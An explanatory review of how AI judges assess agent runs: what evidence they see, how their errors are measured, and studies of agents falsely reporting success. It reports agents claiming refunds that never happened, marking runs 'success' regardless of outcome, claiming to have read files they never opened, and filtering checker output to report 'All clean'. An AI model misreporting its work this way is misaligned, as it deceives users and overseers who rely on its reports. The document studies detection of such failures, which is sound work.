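# What evidence AI judges of agent runs see: transcripts, final state and reference solutions

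## What can a judge of an agent's run be shown?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in software. It calls tools, runs code, clicks and types until it stops and reports on the task. Developers then need to know whether it completed the task, both to score agents on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and to train them, since a run that counts as a success earns a reward or becomes an example to imitate. People can make this decision, but slowly and at some expense. A program can make it if someone has written a check for that task. Often a second language model, called the judge, makes it.

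A judge can be shown the agent's messages, a log of its actions, screenshots, and the changes the run made to files and databases. When a judge marks a failed run as successful, the decisive fact may have been missing from this evidence, or the judge may have overlooked it. Providing more evidence only fixes the problem of missing facts.

### Runs, states and judges

The record of one run is its trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, a collection of 1,302 web runs with expert labels, write it as a sequence:

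o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation, each a an action, and each r the agent's stated reasoning for the action. For a web agent, an observation includes a screenshot and an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on the screen. The transcript is the text record of the run, made up of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The agent's account is narrower still, containing only what the agent says about the run in its reasoning and closing message.

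The run also leaves its environment in a final state, s_T, which consists of the files, database records and settings as they stand when the agent stops. This state is distinct from the last observation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, makes the distinction explicit. Its shop database is a state s that neither the agent nor the customer can see. When the agent calls a tool with action a, a Python function maps the pair (s, a) to a new state s′ and an observation o. The agent receives only o, so neither the agent nor a judge that reads only the transcript can see anything in s′ that o leaves out.

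A judge takes the goal g and some evidence E about the run, and returns a verdict J(g, E). Lù and colleagues point out that designers choose very different forms for E, from a bare list of actions to a summary that another model writes from all the observations. This choice limits how accurate any judge can be. If two runs have the same goal and the same E but only one succeeded, J has the same input both times and, random variation aside, must misjudge one of them. Using a better model as the judge can't fix this. If E differs between the two runs and the judge still confuses them, the judge is at fault.

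### One refund, seen five ways

A customer asks an online shop to refund order 1047, a kettle that cost $54. The agent can call two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund, and a browser window shows the order page after each call. The agent ends its run with the message "I've refunded $54 to your card." The shop's refund table has no entry for order 1047, and none appears later.

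The order is invented, but the failure is common enough that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) names it "false success", meaning that the agent claims completion but the state of the environment shows otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent reports a $686 refund that the database has no record of. Advani checked the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, against patterns for claims of completion and admissions of failure, and classed 616 of the runs as false successes.

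A judge that sees only the agent's closing message learns that the agent claims to have issued a refund, and for how much. An agent that had really refunded the kettle would have written the same sentence, so the judge can't tell from the message whether the refund was made.

The value of **the tool log** depends on why the refund is missing. If the agent never called the refund tool, the log contains only a lookup, and a careful judge can reject the agent's claim. If the call failed openly, the log contains an error. In τ-bench, for example, a payment ID that is absent from the customer's profile produces "Error: payment not found", and a judge that sees this line should not pass the run. The harder case is when the tool returned "request accepted" but the payment step later failed without an error and without writing a record. The log is then identical to that of a successful run. In our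 example, this is what happened to order 1047.

A judge can be shown the **last screenshot**, but it reveals whether a refund was recorded only if it was taken after the attempt and shows a page listing the refunds stored for the order. A "Refund submitted" banner just repeats the tool's reply, and an order page with no refunds section leaves the question open. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a run can look successful even though an edit remains unsaved or an operation failed with no visible warning.

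A database query for refunds on order 1047 returns nothing, which shows that no refund exists. A state difference, which lists what changed in the stored state between the start and end of the run, would also reveal unrequested changes, such as the cancellation of a second order. Neither shows what the database should contain. If the shop's policy forbade this refund, the missing refund would be correct and the agent's only fault would be its message.

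**A reference end state** shows what the final state should be. In τ-bench, the task's author writes down the database changes that a correct run makes, and the agent earns its reward only if the final database is identical to the one those changes produce. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this kind of check final-state evaluation. For order 1047, the reference contains one refund of $54 to the original card, but the actual database lacks it, so the run fails. The comparison would also catch an agent that refunded $45 or paid in store credit, while a query that only checked whether a refund exists would pass both.

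Such a check works only if the task has one right outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote the simulated customer's instructions to guarantee this, ran every retail task more than 40 times, and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities. They still say a match may be necessary but is not sufficient, because an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still end with the right database. *A Matter of TASTE* notes that the end state also leaves out efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

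A reference is material that the judge has and the agent does not, such as a worked solution, an answer key or a hidden specification. A rubric is a written list of requirements against which the judge scores the run. Like a reference, it gives the judge a standard but no information about what happened in the run.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
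|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and closing message | Agent | What the agent intended, claimed and told the user | That anything changed |
| Actions and tool calls | Agent | What the agent attempted, and with which arguments | That the attempt took effect |
| Tool outputs | Environment | What the system returned at that moment | Later failures, or effects that the tool does not report |
| Screenshots and accessibility trees | Environment | What the interface displayed at that moment | What the system saved, or what lay off screen |
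| Final state | Environment | Which files, records and settings exist after the run | Whether they are the right ones, or how they came about |
| State difference | Environment, through a comparison of two snapshots | Which stored items changed, including unrequested changes | Whether the user wanted the changes |
| Reference | Task author | Which outcome or answer counts as correct | What this run did |
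| Rubric | Task author, or a model that reads the task | Which requirements to check | Whether the run met them |

### Asserted and attested evidence

Sun and colleagues built a judge that can inspect the machine after a run. They label evidence "attested" if it is an observation of the task's state, and "asserted" if it records what the agent intended or claims. A file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after the action can be attested evidence, while the agent's completion message is asserted. The judge may use asserted evidence to decide where to inspect, but it can never mark a requirement as met on that evidence alone.

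The label depends on the question as well as the source. A screenshot of a completed refund form, taken before the agent pressed the button, is genuine, but as evidence that the refund went through it is only asserted, because it records an intention. The reply "request accepted" is an observation, because it came from the shop's system after the call, but it supports only the claim that the system accepted a request. In the scheme of Sun and colleagues, each requirement ends as met, unmet or unknown, and an observation counts only towards the requirement it addresses. Under a strict reading of these rules, a judge with only the tool log would have to mark the refund as unknown.

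Evidence stored in a database can still be the agent's own claim about whether it succeeded. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents finish by writing a status, "success" or "fail", to a supervisor's database. A judge that queried this field would be reading the agent's assessment of its own run. Advani found that two of the four agent designs in the released AppWorld runs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome.

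Sometimes the judge needs to check the closing message itself. If the customer had asked what the kettle cost, a judge that never saw the message could not tell whether the agent had answered. τ-bench therefore has a second component in its reward, which tests whether the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the string "54.04" for a price. The message is direct evidence of what the agent told the customer, but it is only the agent's claim about whether the money moved.

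### What three web judges receive

Published judges differ considerably in which of these materials they are given. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares the inputs of its own judge, the Universal Verifier, with those of two earlier web judges.

| Judge | Screenshots | Action history | Final answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last N if there are too many (N = 30 by default) | No | Yes | No |
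| WebJudge | Those that a model rates most relevant to the task | Full | No | No |
| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each criterion in the rubric | Full | Yes | Yes, written for each task |

The oldest of the three judges, from *WebVoyager* (2024), is a vision model that reads the task, the agent's response and the last k screenshots, where k can cover the whole run. The judge is told that the screenshots are authentic, that the response may deviate from them, and that it should trust the screenshots if the two conflict. If the response contains something the screenshots don't show, the judge must "choose to believe the content". For order 1047, whose order page has no refund section, a judge following this rule would accept the agent's unsupported sentence and mark the run a success.

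The name also covers more than one set of inputs. The agents in *WebVoyager* could take at most 15 steps, so a window of 15 screenshots held nearly the entire run. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still uses the final 15 screenshots and the final text response, which it calls the standard protocol. If an agent works through a hundred pages, that window leaves out most of the run.

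Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced WebJudge in *An Illusion of Progress?* and chose not to show it the agent's final response. Some agents return none, and they found that the responses others return often contain hallucinations (statements without basis), which led WebVoyager's judge to pass failed runs. In WebJudge, a model first lists the key points that the task explicitly states, much like a rubric without points. A model then rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and the final call receives the key points, the screenshots that scored 3 or more, and the action history. The general version of the prompt also tells the judge to treat actions without a visible result as failures, so the run on order 1047 should fail if the order page has no refund section.

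A judge that isn't shown the agent's final response can still see the agent's own account of the run. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge on the trajectories of Lù and colleagues, they gave it a history in which each entry combined an action with the agent's reasoning for it. If an agent had written "the refund went through, so I can stop" beside its last action, the judge would have seen that claim.

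Leaving out the agent's final answer can also hide a failure from the judge. An annotator working for Rosset and colleagues described a run in which the agent had to list neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. The agent reached the right page and extracted the names, but didn't include them in its final answer to the user. A judge without that answer would see screenshots of the right page and a sensible series of actions, but no sign that the user never received the names.

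The Universal Verifier, which passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs in its builders' tests, treats the agent's final answer as a claim to test. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, before any model sees the run, and screenshots take precedence over what the agent says. A statement with no basis in the evidence counts as a fabrication and fails the run. The claim about order 1047 should therefore fail here too if the page has no refund section, whereas the instructions for WebVoyager's judge lead to the opposite verdict from the same screenshots and claim. The verdicts differ because the two judges have different rules for claims that the screenshots neither support nor contradict, so more screenshots of that page would not resolve the disagreement.

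If the page shows a "Refund submitted" banner, the three judges have much less reason to disagree. The screen supports the claim, and the action history contains a proper refund call. None of the judges queries the shop's refund table, so all three could follow their instructions and pass the run.

### Counting a judge's errors

To measure a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that they accept as the truth. Take 100 invented runs, of which 40 succeeded.

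| | Judge answers "success" | Judge answers "failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Run failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Precision is the share of runs judged successful that really succeeded (36/48, or 75%). Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge marks as successful (36/40, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge marks as successful (12/60, or 20%). The same 12 errors, which would include the false refund, make up 25% of the judge's approvals and 20% of the failed runs, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

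Lù and colleagues make precision their main measure because of how developers use judges in training. In rejection fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on only the runs that the judge approves. At 75% precision, a quarter of those runs are failures that the model learns to imitate. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, so a judge that looks adequate on easy tasks can be a poor filter on hard ones. If only 10 of the 100 runs had succeeded, a judge with the same recall and false positive rate would approve 9 good runs and 18 bad ones, and its precision would drop to 33%.

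The judge in the table agrees with the labels on 84 runs out of 100. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. The judge answers "success" 48% of the time and the labels do so 40% of the time, so two unrelated raters with these habits would agree on 0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 50.4% of runs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

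κ = (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.68

*WebVoyager* reports that its judge, when shown the full run, agreed with human labels 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. If 90 runs in 100 fail, a judge that always answers "failure" agrees with the labels 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

Some judges return a score, such as a degree of confidence, and the user picks the threshold above which a run passes. AUROC measures how well the scores rank runs, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For the yes-or-no verdicts in the table, AUROC is the average of the share of successes recognised (90%) and the share of failures recognised (80%), or 0.85.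 The choice of which cases count as positive is a convention. Advani is looking for false successes, so the positive case is a false claim of success, and a high AUROC means that the judge's scores separate such claims from the runs in the comparison group.

All of these figures are only as reliable as the labels behind them. In τ-bench the label comes from the database, so order 1047 counts as a failure whatever the screen displayed. Xue and colleagues had at least two people label each run from the task description, the action history and the screenshots. Annotators who saw the "Refund submitted" banner would have had every reason to label the run a success, and a judge that made the same mistake would have been marked correct. Lù and colleagues let their experts consult the environment itself where screenshots were insufficient, which reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. An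 expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 of the runs that Lù's annotators had labelled successful and found that 8 were failures under stricter guidelines.

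## Do judges who read the transcript notice false claims?

Advani tested five language models on runs in which the agent had failed but claimed to have finished. None of the five separated these runs from real successes much better than chance, and Advani concluded that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it. If so, giving such judges more evidence would help them little, but the experiment is much weaker evidence for this explanation than for the judges' poor performance.

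### How Advani found the false claims

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, which covers airline, retail and telecom customer service. The benchmark's scoring program had passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730. Advani sorted the failed runs by checking their closing messages against two sets of text patterns. The patterns for claims of completion include "successfully", "has been", and "refunded" followed by a dollar amount. The patterns for admissions and hand-offs include "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counted as a false success if its message matched only the first set, as an honest failure if it matched only the second, and as ambiguous if it matched both or neither. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

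Human labels agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of 200 failures checked from the two clear groups (κ = 0.86). The patterns are therefore good at finding confident messages, but a confident message in a failed run can be true. Suppose the shop from the earlier example forbids refunds after 30 days, and the agent refunds order 1047 on day 45. The refund is in the database, so the sentence "I've refunded $54 to your card" is true. The run still fails because the correct end state contains no refund, and the patterns class it as a false success. An agent that makes one requested change, reports it truthfully and forgets a second would get the same label. A run can also fail with a correct database, because τ²-bench keeps τ-bench's check of the agent's messages (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

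On AppWorld, Advani could label false successes without relying on the agent's wording. A run counted as a false success if the agent's status field read "success" but the run failed the benchmark's unit tests, which check what changed in the apps. Advani excluded the two agent designs that always write "success" on finishing, along with runs that stopped without writing any status. That left 1,879 failed runs. The agent had claimed success in 1,425 of them and admitted failure in 454.

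### How common are false successes?

False successes make up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, but only about one in ten of all runs, because most runs there succeed. In telecom they make up 3% of failures, or 15 of 4,050 runs.

In telecom, the simulated customer has tools too, and can check some of the agent's work by looking at a simulated phone to see whether the data connection works. In the other two domains, only the agent has tools. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because the data contain only one such domain. The patterns may also miss some telecom claims, since they use the vocabulary of bookings and refunds, and "Your mobile data is working again" matches neither set. Missed claims can't explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were really a false success,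 the share would rise only to 21%, less than half the figure for airlines.

The share of false successes also varies widely between models. Among failed τ²-bench runs, it is 13% for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before acting, and Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

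On AppWorld the overall share is 75.8%, ranging from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. This share depends heavily on the filter, which leaves out 1,042 runs that stopped without writing a status in the two designs Advani kept. If all of those runs failed and are counted as failures without a claim, the share drops to about 49%. The AppWorld agents also use much older models than the τ²-bench agents, so comparing the two benchmarks doesn't show whether coding agents make more false claims than customer-service agents.

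### Five judges and six conditions

For the judge experiment, Advani drew about 95 false successes, 105 real successes and 105 honest failures from the τ²-bench runs. Each judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence, which Advani converted into a score for how likely the run was to be a false success. The main comparison sets false successes against real successes, and all five judges worked under five conditions:

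- the full transcript
- the transcript without the agent's closing message
- the full transcript with a checklist of five things to verify
- only the customer's requests, the tool calls and the tool outputs
- the full transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn

Three of the judges also received the task specification, placed before the full transcript. The specification contained the customer's scenario, the list of expected actions and the evaluation criteria, so these judges knew more about the task than the agent did. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

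| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.488 | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.521 | 0.534 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.522 |
| No agent text | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.479 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
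| With specification | 0.632 | not run | 0.529 | 0.528 | not run |

The best score is 0.640, from Sonnet without the closing message. The same judge scored 0.632 with the specification. With about 200 runs in the comparison, each score has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so most of the differences within the table could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the low scores overall. All five judges are now old models, and we can't tell from the table how well current ones would do.

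The checklist may have led judges to mark down some successful runs. Its last item is whether the run contains "any errors, refusals, or hand-offs", but on this benchmark the correct response to a customer is sometimes to refuse or to hand over to a human.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found an equally weak judge on a very different set of runs. Only 64 of their 660 τ-bench runs succeeded, and in most of the failures the agent stopped and handed the customer to a human. Their judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, called 99% of the runs failures. Ranking the runs by the probability of failure it gave produced an AUROC of 0.433, with a 95% interval from 0.358 to 0.501. Ranking them by number of steps did better, at 0.716. Naagarajan and Streif explain that success depends on the final database, which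 the text doesn't show, and that a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

### What the text classifiers learned

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the same kind of text. They count words and word pairs, give more weight to rare ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. When the training and test data shared no tasks, the two word-count classifiers scored 0.825 and 0.849, and a small neural network did no better. These programs can't check a refund or follow an argument, so their scores seem to show that the transcripts contain enough information to detect false success.

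The transcript contains clues to the label, but the label depends on the wording of the agent's closing message. A run can be labelled a false success only if that message contains a phrase like "has been" and no phrase like "I cannot". Advani didn't select the real successes this way, so a classifier can rule out false success whenever the agent apologises, without using any information about the outcome. The selection also puts a judge at a disadvantage if it treats confidence as a sign of success, because every false success in the test sounds confident and some of the real successes don't.

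Advani checked for this circularity. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.924. Both figures are for a random split of the data, where the classifier reaches 0.94 because many of the test tasks also appear in its training data, so they don't show how well it would do on new tasks. When the word-count classifiers are tested on a new domain, where the vocabulary is different, their AUROC falls to between 0.67 and 0.70, only a little above the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest of them recovers to about 0.8.

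A text monitor's accuracy can also depend on which model simulates the customer. Naagarajan and Streif scored runs by how much their text differed from the text of known successful runs. This method reached an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547 when a local open model did.

In Advani's comparison, a human reviewer who checks the 10% of runs that the classifier scores highest would see 72% of all false successes. With the best judge, Sonnet without the closing message, the reviewer would see 13%. But the two were tested on different mixes of runs. The published precision and recall imply that false successes were about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge's top 10% would contain at most 22% of the false successes.

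The judge still does poorly after correcting for the mix. At this threshold, it flagged about 13% of the false successes and 8% of the real ones. With the classifier's mix, the judge's published results imply that reviewing 10% of runs would find roughly 15% of the false successes. The classifier's 72% is probably too high for new tasks, because a recall that high fits the AUROC of 0.94 from the random split. An AUROC of 0.83 would give about 45% if the scores were normally distributed. The classifier still clearly outperforms the judge, but half of the runs it flags at this budget are false alarms, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should look at.

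### Did the judges have the information?

The refund on order 1047 failed silently after the tool accepted the request. Such a failure is unlikely in τ²-bench, whose tools are small programs acting on a local database. *UniACE* (2026), which converts the benchmark to a common format, describes each call as loading the current state, applying the business rules and saving the result. A judge that sees every call and output in full can therefore work out what the agent changed, and reject a false claim that the agent issued a refund.

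A judge can recognise other failures only if it knows what the agent should have done. To recognise the forbidden refund on day 45, it must know the shop's policy. Advani's prompts for the judges contain a short instruction, the run and a question. The format Advani describes for the classifiers' runs includes the customer's and agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, but not the policy. It also cuts tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300. Advani doesn't say whether the judges received the same shortened text. If they did, a long order record would have been cut off.

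The simulated customer can also cause a failure that doesn't show in the transcript. If it asks for the wrong item, an agent that does exactly as asked will fail, but a judge will see a satisfied customer and a correct series of tool calls. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of the retail conversations they examined from the original τ-bench, and critical errors in 12%. In telecom, where tools constrain the customer's behaviour, the figures were 16% and 6%. Some of the expected answers may be wrong too, since *ReIn* (2026) reports noisy annotations in the τ-bench tasks, and a judge that correctly disagreed with a wrong answer would be marked wrong.

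The specification rules out most of these explanations. It states what the customer was supposed to ask for and which actions a correct run contains, so in most cases a judge could compare that list with the calls in the log. Three judges had the specification, and the best scored 0.632. This is Advani's strongest evidence that judges fail to use the information they have, and it is hard to explain in any other way unless the log was cut short.

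The specification was added to the full transcript, including the closing message, so the right comparison is with scores on that transcript alone. Sonnet scored 0.632 with the specification and 0.576 without it, GPT-4o gained 0.041 and Llama lost 0.002. Advani instead compares Sonnet's 0.632 with the 0.640 it scored without the closing message, which makes the specification look useless. The changes from the full transcript alone are small enough to be noise, but they don't support the claim that more information made no difference.

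It is also unclear whether confident language misled the judges, as Advani proposes. The evidence for this is that judges rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes. The AUROC for comparing the two groups was between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of judge and condition without the specification. But ten of those combinations had no closing message, and five of the ten had no agent text at all. In those five, something in the requests, calls and outputs must have produced the same ranking. An honest failure may look more like a failure in the log, for example because the agent made no changes before handing the customer over.

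A more direct test found that wording had a moderate effect. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, without changing the tool calls. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs, which is a serious weakness in a judge. Removing the closing message from ordinary runs changed the AUROC by between −0.02 and +0.08, so confident endings can't be the main reason for the low scores.

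Overall, these judges were poor at finding the runs Advani had labelled. In the specification condition, they probably failed to use decisive evidence. In the other five conditions, they may have done the same, but the poor results could also come from missing policies, faulty simulated customers, or labels that don't match whether the agent's claim was true.

### The AppWorld test contains no successes

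Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.537. That test used 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, so all 200 runs had failed. A judge that correctly marked them all as failures with equal confidence would score exactly 0.5. The AUROC measures whether a judge is more confident that one kind of run failed than the other, which has little to do with whether it would accept a false claim.

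Sonnet's AUROC was 0.368 when it saw only the agent's calls, 0.289 when it also saw the task, and 0.274 with a reminder that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change. Advani interprets this as the judge getting worse with more context, but Sonnet may only have grown more certain about the honest failures. AUROC doesn't measure how many false successes Sonnet passed.

The judges also saw only a list of names such as "POST_amazon_orders", without the arguments or the replies. A judge could learn from this that the agent had placed an order, but not what it had ordered or whether the shop had accepted it. This evidence was insufficient, however the judges used it. The classifier's score of 0.953 on AppWorld shows how well a program can predict which failed agents will claim success. Like the judges' scores, it doesn't measure the ability to tell a completed task from a failed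 one.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a test without successful runs can be misleading. He inserted faults into correct runs and gave a judge with 14 billion parameters only the request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still failed between 34% and 76% of those runs because it fails many runs of any kind. Mohammadi therefore subtracts from recall the rate at which the judge fails the original, correct runs. For faults that left the outcome intact, this reduces a recall of 45% to a difference of about 5 percentage points.

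Advani's single-author paper appeared at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Workshop papers usually get lighter review than papers in the main programme. The abstract on the conference site covers only the τ²-bench results, which are the stronger part of the judge experiment.

### Claims about what the agent read

It is easier to test whether a judge uses its evidence when the log shows whether a claim is true. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. The judge compared the two and marked the requirement as unmet. The paper observes that its judge could generally identify such cases, but gives no measured rate.

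Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a claim that a program can check, namely that the agent has read the files it was asked to review. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. Every proprietary model could fit all the files for any one task in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

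The program counted a file as touched if a tool's output contained at least one line that occurs only in that file, even if the agent saw nothing else in it. A file name or a search command alone didn't count. Files read by subagents (agents to which the first one delegates work) also counted. Under this generous rule, agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%.

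Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how the agents had described those 774 runs. For each run, it saw the agent's final reply, any saved report that the reply didn't already reproduce, and the program's list of touched and untouched files. It did not see the transcript, the files or the tool outputs. The judge decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a complete review, not mentioned the gap or admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two misleading.

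| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Of these, claimed a complete review | Of these, left the gap unmentioned | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
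| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |

Across all models, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 files in full. Other reports were more evasive. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

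These rates come from difficult tasks and shouldn't be read as general rates of false claims. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, after finding that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Gemini's figure covers only two of the five tasks because Gemini refused the other three.

This study can't show whether a judge would find the false claims in a transcript, because its judge was never given a transcript. A program compiled a list, and the model only compared the agent's wording with it. The model's verdicts on this narrower task were stable. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times on identical input, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or had only failed to mention the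 gap. Agreement doesn't prove the verdicts were right, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

### The same log, read in two ways

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, tested judges on the log itself. They sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and compared each claim with the messages and tool records that preceded it. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or it went beyond what the log established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

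Many of these reports described real work inaccurately. In a related set of cases, agents admitted their errors after users challenged them. One had reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production. The log contained a successful health check, but it was for an older version of the software. Another had filtered a code checker's output down to the line with the number of files checked, 236, and reported "All clean". A judge looking only for a successful tool output would find one in both cases, so to catch the error it has to notice that the output doesn't support the claim.

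Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the log, which it could read and search, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its allegations were correct. They then used the same model in a structured procedure called FaithDetector, which picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the log, and looks for types of error that the researchers had identified in earlier cases. FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its allegations were correct.

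Both methods had the same evidence. It was enough to judge the claims, because the human annotators had labeled them from the same log and the test left out claims they couldn't settle. The plain prompt's misses are therefore failures to use the evidence, which Advani's experiment could not establish as clearly. Some of these misses were avoidable, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

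One of FaithDetector's false alarms involved a claim that the log could not confirm. An agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The log showed that the file had been absent and that the command had succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because a successful installation normally creates that file. FaithDetector rejected it as unconfirmed, which was scored as an error. Under their rule, the annotators would probably also accept the claimed refund on order 1047, because an accepted request normally leads to a refund. FaithDetector, under its stricter rule, would flag that claim, but it would also flag every real refund where the tool gave the same reply.

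## How far does the agent's own account sway the verdict?

An agent's account can mislead a judge that sees nothing else, and it can also mislead one that has better evidence. To test the first problem, researchers give the judge the agent's answer, then add the log of the agent's tool calls and check whether the judge catches more failures. To test the second, they give the judge a log or a set of screenshots, then add the agent's reasoning or replies and check whether its verdicts get worse. If a judge does badly with only the answer, that is a reason to show it the log, but not to hide the agent's reasoning from a judge that already has the log.

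### Adding the log to the answer

Mohammadi makes the first comparison most cleanly, using a program that inserts faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. When his judge saw only the request and the reply, it could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and was told to check each one, it marked all 200 runs with such a fault as failures, and none of the 100 correct runs.

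These two judges had different instructions as well as different evidence, so Mohammadi also tested a judge that saw every step but was asked only about the reply. On the same kinds of fault, this judge failed faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct runs. The gap was 0 points for the judge that saw only the reply and 100 points for the one told to check each step. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing the log, and the rest came from the instruction.

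The test is easy for a judge that has the log, because every correct run follows nearly the same six-step script. In 75 of the 200 faulty runs, the reply also states a different refund amount from the one in the log. Even so, a model with 8 billion parameters judged all 100 correct runs to be failures when it had the same log and instructions.

The log helped much less when the fault was in the reply itself. In 50 runs, the program added one of four promises to the customer that nothing in the log supported. The 14-billion-parameter judge that checked each step caught one of these promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Although it was very good at checking the agent's actions, it rarely checked the agent's statements, even with the log and the desk's written procedure, which allows a reply to assert only what the agent has observed.

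*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) ran judges with and without the log on 1,917 runs, but asked them different questions. The agents had to find which file defines a given function or class in one of 16 public Python projects, using tools that list directories and read files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged each answer in two roles, with five votes in each. As the "trace-blind" judge, it saw the question and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. As the "trace-aware" judge, it also saw the tool calls and their results, and decided whether they supported every factual claim in the answer.

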